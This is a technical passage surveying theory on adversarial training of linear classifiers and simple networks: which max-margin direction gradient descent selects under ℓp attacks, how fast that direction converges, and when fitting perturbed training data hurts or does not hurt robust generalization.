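| Diagonal network | 0.001 | above 0.999 |

With further training, the margin approaches its maximum of 1 for every α > 0. A small initialization scale α matters in practice because the strong feature's weight then becomes much larger than the other weights before the loss gets low. Tsilivis and colleagues use α = 0.001 in their simulations for this reason.

For general data, they rely on a theorem from Lv and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. It covers homogeneous networks, whose output changes by a fixed power of c when all parameters are multiplied by c. Doubling every u, for example, quadruples the output of a diagonal network. If gradient descent with infinitely small steps drives the adversarial loss to zero, the parameters converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions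 of

minimize ½(‖u₊‖₂² + ‖u₋‖₂²) subject to zᵢ·w ≥ 1 + δ‖w‖∗ for every i.

Proposition 4.8 of Tsilivis and colleagues identifies what this problem means for the weights w. For each feature,

|wⱼ| = |u₊ⱼ² − u₋ⱼ²| ≤ u₊ⱼ² + u₋ⱼ²,

with equality when one of the two squares is zero. The cheapest way to represent w therefore costs ½‖w‖₁, and the problem amounts to finding the smallest ℓ1 norm that fits every perturbed point. (The main text omits the factor of ½, which changes the optimal value but not the solution.) Under ℓ∞ attacks, this is the matched case, so the best solution has the largest ℓ∞ margin.

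The proposition describes the best solution, but the theorem guarantees only a first-order point, which may not be the best because the problem in u is not convex. In the example, a classifier that puts all its weight on one faint feature has a margin of 0.1 and also satisfies the first-order conditions for δ < 0.1, because a parameter at zero has zero gradient. The exact formula rules out this outcome for one clean training point and positive α. Tsilivis and colleagues believe that convergence to the best solution can be proved for robustly separable data, but they do not give a proof.

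### Deep and convolutional linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices into one weight vector w. If each layer is fully connected, the extra layers do not change the preferred classifier on clean data. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that gradient descent with infinitely small steps still favors the maximum ℓ2 margin, although the training path is quite different.

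For adversarial training of deep linear networks on separable data, Lv and Zhu prove that the product of the layers' weights, w, converges in direction to the max-margin solution of the original, unperturbed data. For ℓ2 attacks, this agrees with the result for one layer, where the attack does not change the selected direction. But the claim cannot hold for ℓ∞ attacks in general. Lv and Zhu's theorem on homogeneous networks also applies to deep linear ones, and the first-order condition for the first layer requires w to be a nonnegative combination of the attacked inputs with the lowest score. In the two-point example with δ = 1/8, the clean direction (2, 1) does not satisfy this condition, because the only attacked input with the lowest score is (3/8, 1/8), and (2, 1) is not a multiple of it. The direction (3, 1), which one layer also selects, satisfies the condition.

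Feng and Paudice note that this analysis restricts gradient descent to step sizes exponentially small in the dimension. They say the same of Lyu and Zhu's later paper, *Analyzing the Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training from a Generalized Margin Perspective* (2025).

Convolutional layers change which classifier gradient descent selects. In a two-layer linear convolutional network, gradient descent on clean data favors weights whose Fourier coefficients have a small ℓ1 norm. Faghri and colleagues deduce that, for almost all separable datasets and under conditions on convergence, a network trained this way is maximally robust to perturbations whose Fourier coefficients are each limited in size. Their simulation was consistent with this result, but the network approached maximum robustness slowly.

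### When a small ℓ1 norm helps on new data

A classifier can have a large attack-norm margin on the training set and still be inaccurate on new points. Earlier work by Yin and colleagues and by Awasthi and colleagues recommended keeping the dual norm small to improve accuracy on new points. Tsilivis and colleagues find that the better norm to keep small also depends on the data.

They assume that some weight vector θ labels every possible input correctly, even after the attack. The proof also needs θ to be scaled so that its worst-case scores are at least 1. The robust classifier with the smallest ℓr norm then has ‖w‖_r ≤ ‖θ‖_r. Its robust error is the probability that an attacker can make it misclassify a new point. Under ℓ∞ attacks, ignoring constants and a confidence term that is the same in both cases, the bounds on this error are:

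- for the ℓ1 norm, ‖θ‖₁ (max‖xᵢ‖_∞ √(log p) + δ)/√n;
- for the ℓ2 norm, ‖θ‖₂ (max‖xᵢ‖₂ + δ√p)/√n.

Both bounds come from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels. An attack lowers each score by δ‖w‖₁. With random labels, these reductions mostly cancel, leaving an average of about δ‖w‖₁/√n. The attack's contribution to the bound is therefore proportional to the largest ℓ1 norm in the class. Limiting the ℓ2 norm still allows an ℓ1 norm up to √p times as large, hence the factor of √p in the second bound.

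Now suppose that the nonzero entries of θ and of the inputs are of constant size. A dense vector has about p of them and a sparse one has k. Leaving out the common factor 1/√n, the bounds become:

| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 bound | ℓ2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | p√(log p) + δp | p + δp |
| Sparse | Dense | k√(log p) + δk | √(kp) + δ√(kp) |
| Dense | Sparse | p√(log p) + δp | √(kp) + δp |
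| Sparse | Sparse | k√(log p) + δk | k + δ√(kp) |

When both are sparse, the better norm depends on the attack size δ. With p = 512 and k = 4, the bounds are about 10 + 4δ for the ℓ1 norm and 4 + 45δ for the ℓ2 norm, so the ℓ2 bound is lower until δ reaches about 0.15. Including the omitted constants would change this threshold.

With dense true weights and sparse inputs, the ℓ2 bound is lower even though the attack is ℓ∞. A larger attack budget δ cannot reverse this within the assumptions. An input with k nonzero features has a score of at most order k, and the attack reduces θ's score by about δp. For θ to classify the input correctly under attack, δp can be at most of order k, which is smaller than the √(kp) already in the ℓ2 bound.

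These are upper bounds, so a lower one predicts a smaller error without proving it.

### Simulations with linear classifiers

To test the predictions, Tsilivis and colleagues generated datasets with 512 features and between 64 and 1,024 training points, labelled by a random linear classifier. They compared coordinate descent, gradient descent, and gradient descent on a diagonal network. For each dataset, they first estimated the maximum ℓ∞ margin by running coordinate descent on clean data. They then trained with a fraction of that margin as the perturbation budget. They measured the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on 262,144 new points, using the same budget for both.

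With dense weights and dense inputs, all three methods generalized about equally well on clean data. When training data were scarce and the attack budget was half the maximum margin, the generalization gap for gradient descent was more than 20 percentage points larger than for the other two. The bounds predicted a smaller difference.

But this simulation does not meet the bounds' assumptions. With 64 training points, the minimum ℓ2-norm solution of Xw = y implies a maximum ℓ∞ margin of at least about 0.15, so the budget was at least about 0.075. The true weights have an ℓ1 norm about 18 times their ℓ2 norm, so an attacker can shift their score by at least about 1.35 standard deviations. Under attack, the true weights classify fewer than one in five new points correctly. Coordinate descent's advantage here therefore cannot come from recovering the true weights more accurately. It more likely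 comes from concentrating the weights on fewer features, which reduces how far an attacker can shift the score.

In the same setting, gradient descent generalized better than coordinate descent on clean test data, so choosing the optimizer for robustness did not remove the tradeoff with accuracy.

When only about four of the true weights were nonzero and the inputs were dense, coordinate descent and the diagonal network did better than gradient descent on clean data, and the difference grew under an attack whose size was a quarter of the maximum margin. When the weights were dense and the inputs very sparse, coordinate descent did no better than gradient descent, which is consistent with the bounds.

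### Experiments with neural networks

Tsilivis and colleagues also compared gradient descent with sign gradient descent under ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Networks were too hard to train with coordinate descent.

The first networks had one hidden layer and distinguished 2s from 7s after training on small random subsets. Without an attack, gradient descent and sign gradient descent generalized about equally well. With δ = 0.2, both reached 100 percent robust accuracy on the training images, but sign gradient descent was 4.11 percentage points better on test images, averaged over three seeds. Only gradient descent showed a late rise in robust test error.

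The linear theory does not explain this result. For a linear classifier, sign gradient descent is suited to defending against ℓ1 attacks, and in the two-point example it had the lowest ℓ∞ margin of the three methods. The experiment suggests that the choice of optimizer matters more under attack, but it does not show that the rule for choosing one for linear models also applies here.

The ranking reversed for convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, with gradient descent outperforming sign gradient descent. Its lead tended to grow with larger budgets and fewer training images. In the hardest of these settings, Tsilivis and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.001, so part of the difference may reflect how far each optimizer had progressed rather than the classifier it would eventually select.

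## How fast the margin grows during adversarial training

Gradient descent reaches its limiting direction u only after infinitely many steps, so the classifier that training returns also depends on how fast the weights w converge to that direction. The **directional error** is the distance ‖w/‖w‖₂ − u‖₂. On clean data, the weights grow only like log t after t steps and the error shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving the error can require squaring the number of steps. Adversarial training can converge much faster than this, or slower, depending on the attack norm, the budget and the step size.

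### Refitting to past adversarial examples

One form of adversarial training chooses a new classifier each round without using gradients for the weights. It first computes the worst perturbation of every training point for the current classifier and adds the perturbed points to a growing collection. It then picks any classifier that separates the original points and the whole collection. If the perturbation size δ is smaller than the maximum margin γ, such a classifier always exists, because the maximum-margin classifier separates all of these points.

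It seems that the growing collection should soon rule out fragile classifiers. Charles and colleagues prove that it may take exponentially many rounds under ℓ2 attacks. Their example has two training points, γv with label +1 and −γv with label −1, where v is a unit vector. Multiplied by their labels, both are z = γv. Suppose the current classifier w has length 1 and a small margin, w·z = ε. Its adversarial example is z − δw. Another unit-length classifier w′ with the same small margin separates this example if

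w′·(z − δw) = ε − δ w′·w > 0, that is, if w′·w < ε/δ.

Refitting can therefore keep returning classifiers with margin ε as long as each new one has an inner product below ε/δ with all the earlier ones. A set of directions kept apart in this way is a spherical code. Such sets can be enormous in high dimensions, where random directions are nearly orthogonal. Charles and colleagues show that the margin can stay at or below ε for

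½ exp(c(p − 1)ε²/(γ + ε)²)

rounds, where c is a constant. With 1,000 features, γ = 1, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, a standard estimate for random directions gives more than 10²³ rounds.

This example assumes that training picks the worst separator in every round. A support vector machine would find the maximum margin in the first round. Still, fitting all past adversarial examples does not by itself guarantee a large margin quickly.

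### Gradient steps on adversarial examples

Gradient updates avoid the problem. The simplest case is an adversarial version of the perceptron, a classical algorithm that changes the weights only when it finds a mistake. Starting from zero, it looks for a point whose worst-case score is not positive and adds z − δw/‖w‖₂, the attacked input times its label, to the weights. If the inputs have length at most 1, Charles and colleagues prove that it stops after at most

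((1 + δ)/(γ − δ))²

updates. The proof compares two bounds on the weights after k updates:

1. Each update increases w·u by at least γ − δ, where u is the maximum ℓ2-margin direction. So ‖w‖₂ ≥ k(γ − δ).
2. Each update happens at a worst-case score of zero or less, so it increases ‖w‖₂² by at most (1 + δ)². So ‖w‖₂ ≤ √k(1 + δ).

Both can hold only while k is within the limit. When the algorithm stops, every worst-case score is positive and the margin exceeds δ. In the two-point example, it stops after at most nine updates, however many features there are.

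Charles and colleagues show that when gradient descent minimizes the logistic loss under ℓ2 attacks of radius δ, the worst-case training loss falls like log²t/t after t steps. This is faster than the usual 1/√t rate for convex functions with kinks because the ℓ2 norm has a kink only at zero, and the weights stay away from zero after the first step. Once the average worst-case loss over the n training points is below log(2)/n, each point's loss is at most log 2. Every worst-case score is then at least zero, so the margin is at least δ.

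The number of steps needed is polynomial in n and 1/(γ − δ). Charles and colleagues put it at roughly 1/(γ − δ)², ignoring other factors. But the largest step size they allow shrinks in proportion to γ − δ, which raises the count to about n/(γ − δ)³. They prove a similar polynomial bound for stochastic gradient descent, which attacks one randomly chosen point per step. That bound applies to the average of the weights over training and holds with high probability.

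Their evidence that clean gradient descent can need exponentially many steps is a single training point, (1, 0) with label +1, and starting weights (0, c). Clean training never changes the useless second weight, so the first must outgrow it. The published lower bound on the steps needed for margin δ, exp(c/(1 − δ)), is wrong. For c = 1 and δ = 0.5 it is about 7, but the margin is already 0.66 after two steps. With a step size of 1, the first weight is at most log(1 + t) after t steps, which gives the correct bound

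exp(cδ/√(1 − δ²)) − 1.

This is still exponential in c. With c = 5 and δ = 0.9, clean training needs about 30,000 steps to reach a margin of 0.9, while adversarial training with the same step size needs seven because the attack shrinks the second weight. The example depends on bad initial weights, since clean gradient descent finds the right direction in one step when it starts from zero weights.

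Charles and colleagues also compared budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on a two-dimensional dataset with maximum margin 1 and on measurements of iris flowers. On both datasets, the margin quickly reached the budget during adversarial training and then grew much more slowly.

### A budget close to the maximum margin

Under ℓ2 attacks, clean and adversarial training have the same limiting direction u for every δ < γ, so their speeds can be compared directly. Li and colleagues show that, for the exponential loss, the part of the weights perpendicular to u stays below a constant K if the support vectors span the whole space. The directional error is then at most about K/‖w‖₂, so the direction converges as fast as the weights grow.

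The attack makes them grow faster. For the exponential loss, the adversarial gradient step equals

exp(δ‖w‖₂) × (clean gradient step − a multiple of w).

Subtracting a multiple of w shrinks the weight vector without changing its direction. The direction therefore evolves under ℓ2 adversarial training as it would under gradient descent on clean data with exponentially growing step sizes.

If the weights already point along u and all points have the same score, the length of the weights has an exact formula for very small steps:

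‖w‖₂ = log(1 + (γ − δ)²t)/(γ − δ),

where t is the number of steps times the step size. For γ = 1 and t = 1,000,000 it gives:

| Budget δ | Length of the weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 156 |
| 0.99 | 462 |
| 0.998 | 805 |
| 0.9999 | 100 |

With any fixed attack budget δ below the maximum margin γ, the growth is still logarithmic, and the attack improves only the constant. A polynomial rate requires γ − δ to shrink roughly like 1/√T, where T is the planned number of steps. A budget even closer to γ slows training again, because the worst-case score barely increases as the weights grow. A budget above γ gives a finite minimizer. The speed-up therefore requires knowing both γ and T in advance.

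With such a budget, Li and colleagues bound 1 − cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between w and u, by a quantity of order 1/√T, up to logarithms. For unit vectors, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos). Taken at face value, their theorem therefore gives a directional error of order T^(−1/4) and requires about 1/ε⁴ steps for an error of ε. Yet they report 1/ε². The smaller count is correct, because their proof includes an unnecessary term, the inner product of u with the perpendicular part of the weights, which is zero. Without it,

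1 − cos ≤ K²/‖w‖₂²,

and the directional error is of order 1/√T. (The printed budget also makes the logarithm in their lower bound on ‖w‖₂ negative, which a slightly larger gap between δ and γ repairs.)

The constants are a bigger concern for overparameterized models. With p > n, the support vectors can't span all p dimensions. They only need to span the inputs, because gradient descent from zero never leaves that span. But if the inputs are linearly independent, this requires every training point to be a support vector. The step count also contains a factor n^(1+1/α), where α measures how strongly the support vectors penalize a departure from u. For orthogonal inputs of length 1, α is about 1/n. With 100 points, the factor is about 10²⁰², even though gradient descent from zero moves straight along u on such data. The theorem describes how the error depends on T, but it is little help in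 estimating how many steps a real problem needs.

In their experiment with four points in two dimensions, Li and colleagues fixed δ at 0.95γ and ran 25,000 steps. The direction of the weight vector converged faster than in clean training, and the loss on clean data fell much faster. The clean loss equals the adversarial loss times exp(−δ‖w‖₂), so a larger weight norm reduces the clean loss even when the classifier hardly changes.

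### Normalized steps

Clean gradient descent is slow because its gradient shrinks with the loss. Normalized gradient descent corrects this by dividing each step by the current loss or the length of the gradient. It doesn't require an attack or an estimate of γ, and ℓ2 adversarial training has no clear speed advantage over it.

*Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) collects the earlier results for clean data. These results track the margin gap, the difference between the largest possible margin and the current one, over t steps. The gap falls like log t/√t in the first analysis of normalized steps and like 1/t with more aggressive steps. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, it falls like 1/t².

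They extend these rates to adversarial training with the exponential loss. For ℓs attacks with 1 < s ≤ 2, normalized gradient descent closes the gap to the largest worst-case margin γ_{2,s}(δ) at a rate of log n/t. Accelerated methods improve this to log n/t². For finite s above 2, the accelerated rate is log n/t. The analysis does not cover ℓ∞ attacks, the most common choice in practice.

The proofs treat training as a repeated game. One player chooses the classifier, and a second puts weight on the training points the classifier handles worst. Adversarial training adds n more players, each choosing the perturbation for one point. Wang and colleagues show that the optimization methods produce the same classifiers as certain learning algorithms playing this game. The margin gap is then at most the players' average regret, which is how much worse they did than the best fixed choice in hindsight.

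### ℓ∞ attacks at any constant step size

Li and colleagues obtained a much slower rate for attacks other than ℓ2. They bound 1 − cos by a quantity of order log n/log t, so the directional error is of order 1/√(log t). Their step size also has to be tiny, because its upper limit contains a factor of about exp(−δ√p). With 10,000 features and δ = 0.1, the limit is below about one-millionth.

Feng and Paudice remove this restriction for the logistic loss under ℓ∞ attacks. Write s for the step size, γ₂ for the largest worst-case margin γ_{2,∞}(δ), and v for the length of the weights along the robust max-margin direction u. From a zero start, they prove that for any constant s > 0,

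v ≥ (1/γ₂) log(1 + sγ₂²t/2),

while the perpendicular part is at most C log log t, for a constant C that depends on the data and the step size. The directional error is therefore of order **log log t/log t**.

The lower bound on v follows from three facts:

- Some support vector of the robust problem always has a worst-case score of at most γ₂v, so its weight in the gradient is at least ½exp(−γ₂v).
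- Every attacked input, multiplied by its label, has an inner product of at least γ₂ with u.
- Each step thus increases v by at least (sγ₂/2)exp(−γ₂v), which means that exp(γ₂v) increases by at least sγ₂²/2.

None of these requires a small step.

The rate can't be improved in general. In the two-point example with inputs (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), Feng and Paudice prove that at δ = 1/4 the directional error divided by (log log t)/(log t) tends to 1. A rough calculation shows why. The attack reduces the first point's second feature to zero, so only the second point adds to the second weight, b. That point's influence relative to the first is exp(−b/4), so b grows like 4 log log t while the first weight grows like 4 log t. At δ = 1/8, however, the exact path given earlier implies an error of order 1/log t. In this example, the extra log log t factor appears only at the budget where the limiting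 second weight first reaches zero.

Both rates are extremely slow. The quantity log log t/log t is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

### The rates in one distance

Wang and colleagues state their rates as margin gaps, but they convert easily. Let w be a unit vector with worst-case margin m and directional error d. The midpoint of w and u has length √(1 − d²/4), so its worst-case score is at most γ_{2,q}(δ) times that length. Because the worst-case score is concave, it is also at least the average of m and γ_{2,q}(δ). Together these give

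**d ≤ 2√((γ_{2,q}(δ) − m)/γ_{2,q}(δ)).**

The directional error is thus at most of the order of the square root of the margin gap, as Wang and colleagues also find. The same inequality turns the margin guarantee of Charles and colleagues into a bound on directional error. If the margin is at least δ, the directional error is at most 2√((γ − δ)/γ), so guaranteeing an error of ε requires a margin gap γ − δ of order ε² and about 1/ε⁶ steps.

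The table omits constants, factors that depend on the data, and logarithms multiplying a power of t.

| Method | Attack in training | Directional error | Steps for error ε | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | none, or ℓ2 with fixed δ | 1/log t | exp(1/ε) | Li and colleagues |
| Gradient descent, δ tuned to t | ℓ2 | t^(−1/6) | 1/ε⁶ | Charles and colleagues |
| Gradient descent, δ tuned to t | ℓ2 | 1/√t | 1/ε² | Li and colleagues |
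| Normalized gradient descent | none, or ℓs with 1 < s ≤ 2 | 1/√t | 1/ε² | Wang and colleagues |
| Accelerated methods | none, or ℓs with 1 < s ≤ 2 | 1/t | 1/ε | Wang and colleagues |
| Accelerated methods | ℓs with 2 < s < ∞ | 1/√t | 1/ε² | Wang and colleagues |
| Gradient descent, tiny steps | any ℓq | 1/√(log t) | exp(1/ε²) | Li and colleagues |
| Gradient descent, any constant step | ℓ∞ | log log t/log t | exp((1/ε) log(1/ε)) | Feng and Paudice |

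The entries converted from margins may be pessimistic because the conversion takes a square root. Under ℓ2 attacks, this is unnecessary when the support vectors span the space, since the margin gap is then proportional to the directional error.

Rows for different attacks also describe different limiting directions, and faster training doesn't make the limit itself more robust.

### Why the loss can stay high under ℓ∞ attacks

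For any fixed dataset, Feng and Paudice's theorem implies that the worst-case loss eventually falls like 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no such rate holds uniformly over datasets. For any budget δ between 0 and 2 and any T > 64/δ, they construct robustly separable data on which, for every constant step size, the loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on δ.

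The earlier example, with one strong feature of size 1 and 10,000 faint features of size 0.1, shows the cause. Suppose δ = 0.5, the step size is 1, and the weights start at zero, where the logistic loss is 0.69. The code sets the sign of a zero weight to 0, as is standard in software.

1. The first step gives every faint feature a weight of 0.05. The attacker can now exploit 10,000 small weights, and the loss rises to about 200.
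2. After the attack, each faint feature equals 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the second step moves the faint weights to −0.35. The loss rises to about 2,100.
3. With negative weights, the attacked feature is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the third step moves the faint weights to 0.25.

The faint weights keep jumping across zero together. Meanwhile, the strong weight adds at most 0.25 to the worst-case score per step, so the loss stays above its starting value for at least 800 steps. Smaller steps shrink the jumps, but they slow the strong weight's growth in the same proportion.

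Feng and Paudice use a single training point of this kind, with one feature of size 2 and 16T⁴ features of size 1/(4T²). Its length is only √5, but the number of features is extreme. With δ = 1, the smallest case covers 65 steps and has about 286 million features.

Their result doesn't contradict the 1/t bounds, because the constants in those bounds depend on the data. Substituting their bounds on the weights into the summed loss gives at most

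n(log t)^(MC) / (1 + sγ₂²t/2), where M = max‖xᵢ‖₂ + δ√p.

The exponent of the "logarithmic factor" thus grows at least like √p if C doesn't shrink. In the two-point example M is about 1, but in the smallest case above it is about 16,900, so the bound is useless at t = 65. The loss bound of Li and colleagues for general attacks similarly fails because it requires a step size below about e^(−16,900). An ℓ2 attack can change an input's length by at most δ, whatever the dimension. For these attacks, the loss bounds of Charles and colleagues and of Li and colleagues contain γ − δ but not p, so they hold uniformly over datasets with the same margin and inputs of length at most 1.

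On the constructed data, the loss also increases infinitely often, but it still tends to zero because the jumps shrink with the gradient. The gain from the strong feature shrinks equally fast, so later jumps can still raise the loss. Earlier work by Wu and colleagues shows that in clean logistic regression, the loss may oscillate at first but eventually decreases at every step, and that a step size proportional to T gives a loss of order 1/T². Neither result holds in general for ℓ∞ adversarial training.

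Feng and Paudice note that the increases also occur between weights where the loss is differentiable, so the choice of slope at the kinks doesn't explain them. That choice does matter at the start, when all the weights are zero. The shortest subgradient of the whole loss there has a zero component for every faint feature, so an algorithm using it would leave the faint weights at zero and converge. This only works if those weights start at exactly zero, because a constant step will generally carry even a tiny nonzero weight past zero.

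### Step size and sharpness in neural networks

Large steps also affect adversarial training of neural networks differently from clean training. The relevant quantity is sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction in weight space. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size s diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/s. In clean training of networks, sharpness often rises to about 2/s and then oscillates around it, which is called the edge of stability.

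Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color images, using gradient descent on all the training images at once. They measured sharpness with the current adversarial examples held fixed. Under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, sharpness first rose and then oscillated with a downward trend. When they replaced the attacks on one network with small random perturbations, sharpness behaved as it does in clean training, so the changing inputs alone don't explain the decline.

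Feng and Paudice reproduce the effect in a model with two parameters, a and b, which predicts b(a + x) and has one training example with input 0 and response 0. Without an attack, the loss is zero whenever a or b is zero, and training from suitable starting values ends at a = 0 with a sharpness near 2/s, where s is the step size. An attacker who can move the input by up to δ can make the prediction nonzero unless b = 0, so training must end at b = 0, where the sharpness is (|a| + δ)². They prove that, for small steps and under a technical assumption, this sharpness is of order s + δ², which is far below 2/s when both s and δ are small.

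## When fitting every perturbed training point hurts generalization

The methods in the previous section drive the worst-case training loss toward its limit faster, but reaching that limit does not always give the best accuracy on new data. Tsilivis and colleagues note that adversarially trained neural networks typically show robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test inputs starts to fall during training while accuracy on attacked training inputs keeps improving. Linear models can also overfit this way, even when every training label is correct. Under other assumptions, though, an adversarially trained model can fit wrong labels and still classify attacked new inputs almost as well as possible.

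### Regression without noise

In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) study linear regression with independent standard normal features and responses equal to x·θ, where ‖θ‖₂ = 1. Both p and n grow while p/n stays fixed. They fit ridge regression to unperturbed data, adding a penalty of λ‖β‖₂² to the mean squared error, and then attack new inputs with ℓ2 perturbations. The perturbations must be perpendicular to θ, so they don't change the true response, and the true weights have zero adversarial risk.

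Let a = 1 − β·θ be the model's shortfall along θ, and let b be the length of the part of β perpendicular to θ. The error on a new input is normal with variance a² + b², and the attacker can add δb to its absolute value. The adversarial risk is therefore

**R_adv = a² + b² + 2δb√(2/π)√(a² + b²) + δ²b².**

Without an attack, a and b matter equally, and the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator has the lowest risk of any ridge solution. Under attack, b matters more. A ridge penalty reduces b and increases a, so some penalty above zero can lower the adversarial risk. At δ = 0.4, the budget in the plots of Donhauser and colleagues, their formulas give these values:

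| p/n | Noise variance | Risk of the interpolator | Risk with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.98 |

The gap remains without noise, but it is small. At p/n = 4, both noiseless models are close to useless under this attack, given that a model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1. Simulations with 1,000 training points closely match the formulas. Since ridge regression behaves much like gradient descent stopped early, Donhauser and colleagues conclude that early stopping also helps.

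In this setting, only the interpolator's length is wrong for the attack. Without noise, the interpolator is the projection of θ onto the span of the training inputs, so no other combination of those inputs points closer to θ. At p/n = 4, halving the interpolator's weights gives a risk of 0.945, slightly lower than any ridge penalty achieves. Once p/n exceeds 1 + π/(2δ²), which is about 11 here, predicting zero beats every other combination of the training inputs.

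The result is also consistent with Hao and Zhang, who attribute exploding adversarial risk to fitting noise. Without noise, the risk under ℓ2 attacks stays bounded, but it can still be higher than the lowest achievable risk.

Donhauser and colleagues leave adversarial training out of their regression analysis because they say it prevents interpolation. Although it does keep the worst-case training loss above zero, the theorem on δ̄ shows that it still fits every unperturbed response exactly when the budget is small enough. With 1,000 noiseless training points and 4,000 features, the ℓ2 formula puts δ̄ at about 0.5, so ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training with a budget of 0.4 would return the interpolator whose risk is 1.02.

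### Classification without label noise

A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weight vector, not its length, so a ridge penalty can improve them only by changing that direction.

For classification, Donhauser and colleagues keep the normal features and let the sign of the first feature determine the label, so θ = (1, 0, …, 0). They use ℓ∞ adversarial training with the logistic loss plus the penalty λ‖w‖₂². If the data are robustly separable, the solution's direction tends to the robust max-margin direction u_{2,∞}(δ) as λ goes to zero. Gradient descent without the penalty converges to the same direction. At test time, the attacker may change every feature except the first.

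With 1,000 training points, 8,000 features and δ = 0.1, reducing the penalty λ eventually makes the classifier fit every perturbed training point. Reducing it further increases the worst-case margin on the training set but substantially raises both clean and adversarial test error. The same pattern appears over 500,000 steps of gradient descent without a penalty, so stopping early helps. Donhauser and colleagues report the size of these differences only in plots.

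The paper also proves exact formulas for both errors as n and p grow together, with a budget proportional to 1/√p. The formulas confirm the advantage of a positive penalty, and simulations at δ = 0.05 agree with them. The paper leaves a proof for early stopping to future work, but cites an earlier proof by Zou, Frei and Gu that early-stopped adversarial training gives robust linear classifiers even with label noise.

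Donhauser and colleagues also barred the training attack from changing the first feature, and the classifier overfitted just as before. They did this to test whether the attack was causing the overfitting by adding noise to the training data. The unrestricted attack can move the first feature by 0.1, which carries about 8 percent of the training points across the true boundary while their labels stay the same.

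### Why the largest training margin uses too many features

The test attack lowers a new point's score by δ times the ℓ1 norm of the weights on the irrelevant features, so it does the most damage when the classifier spreads its weight over many of them. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that a ridge penalty helps by keeping the classifier sparser, and their simulations support this.

A very large penalty shows how. It keeps the weights so small that the logistic loss is nearly a straight line, and training then maximizes the *average* worst-case score instead of the smallest one. Let z̄ be the average of the training inputs multiplied by their labels. The weights are then proportional to

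sign(z̄ⱼ) max(|z̄ⱼ| − δ, 0),

the same rule that gives the limiting direction for a single training point. In the case with 1,000 points and 8,000 features, the first entry of z̄ is about 0.80. The others are random, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A budget of 0.1 removes nearly all of them. About a dozen irrelevant features keep a weight of about 0.01 each, compared with 0.70 for the first feature. I​n the error formula of Donhauser and colleagues, this gives an adversarial error of about 3 percent.

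Without a penalty, the training points closest to the boundary determine the direction of the learned weights. The true weights do badly on those points. They misclassify about 80 of the 1,000 training points under the usual training attack, and their smallest score is only about 0.001 even when the attack can't change the first feature. A classifier can raise the scores of these points only by using features unrelated to the label. In 8,000 dimensions, each training point has large values on some of those features by chance. The resulting weights are specific to the training points and give an ℓ∞ attacker more to exploit at test time.

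Flipping enough training labels at random makes the unpenalized classifier more robust than one trained on correct labels, because the data are then no longer robustly separable and the loss can't go to zero. A training budget above the maximum margin γ can have the same effect, because it acts much like an explicit penalty on the ℓ1 norm. Donhauser and colleagues don't recommend corrupting labels, since a well-chosen ridge penalty always did better in their experiments.

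Robust overfitting almost disappeared when ℓ2 attacks replaced the ℓ∞ attacks. A ridge penalty adds little in this case because it penalizes the ℓ2 norm, and the attack already acts through the same norm. However, the adversarial error at δ = 0.5 remained high even with the best ridge penalty.

A small experiment suggests that robust overfitting without label noise can also occur in neural networks. Donhauser and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, after removing every image that took any of three networks more than 100 passes over the data to fit. The early-stopped networks were still clearly more robust than the fully trained ones.

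### Fitting wrong labels without harm

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, reach a far more favorable conclusion about the same limit. Their inputs form two clusters, x = yμ + ξ, where μ is the center of the positive class and ξ has independent sub-Gaussian entries. A fraction of the labels, at most η, is then wrong. Gradient descent from zero minimizes the worst-case exponential loss under an ℓq attack, for any finite q ≥ 1. The theorem requires the following, up to constants that Chen and colleagues don't specify:

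- p is at least of order n² log n and n‖μ‖₂²;
- δ is below both a constant and the maximum margin γ, and δ‖μ‖∗ is small compared with ‖μ‖₂²;
- η is below a small constant, and the step size is small.

With high probability, the classifier fits every training point, wrong labels included. Under ℓ2 attacks, the limit of training has an adversarial error of at most

**η + exp(−c₁((‖μ‖₂² − 4δ‖μ‖₂)/((c₂ + δ)√p) − δ)²),**

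where c₁ and c₂ are constants. If n is fixed and ‖μ‖₂ grows faster than p^(1/4), but no faster than √p, the second term vanishes. The error then approaches η, which comes from new points whose own labels are wrong.

For q > 2, the last δ in the formula becomes δp^(1/2 − 1/q), and Chen and colleagues limit the budget accordingly. As q grows, the largest budget they allow approaches the order of ‖μ‖₂/p per feature. If μ is spread evenly over the features, each of its entries is √p times as large as ‖μ‖₂/p. The theorem doesn't cover ℓ∞ attacks.

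Overfitting is harmless here for the same reason as in regression on clean data. High-dimensional noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so fitting a mislabelled point barely affects the score of any other point. Chen and colleagues also show that the unperturbed losses of all training points stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training. The mislabelled points therefore can't dominate training, and the contributions of the many correct points add up along μ.

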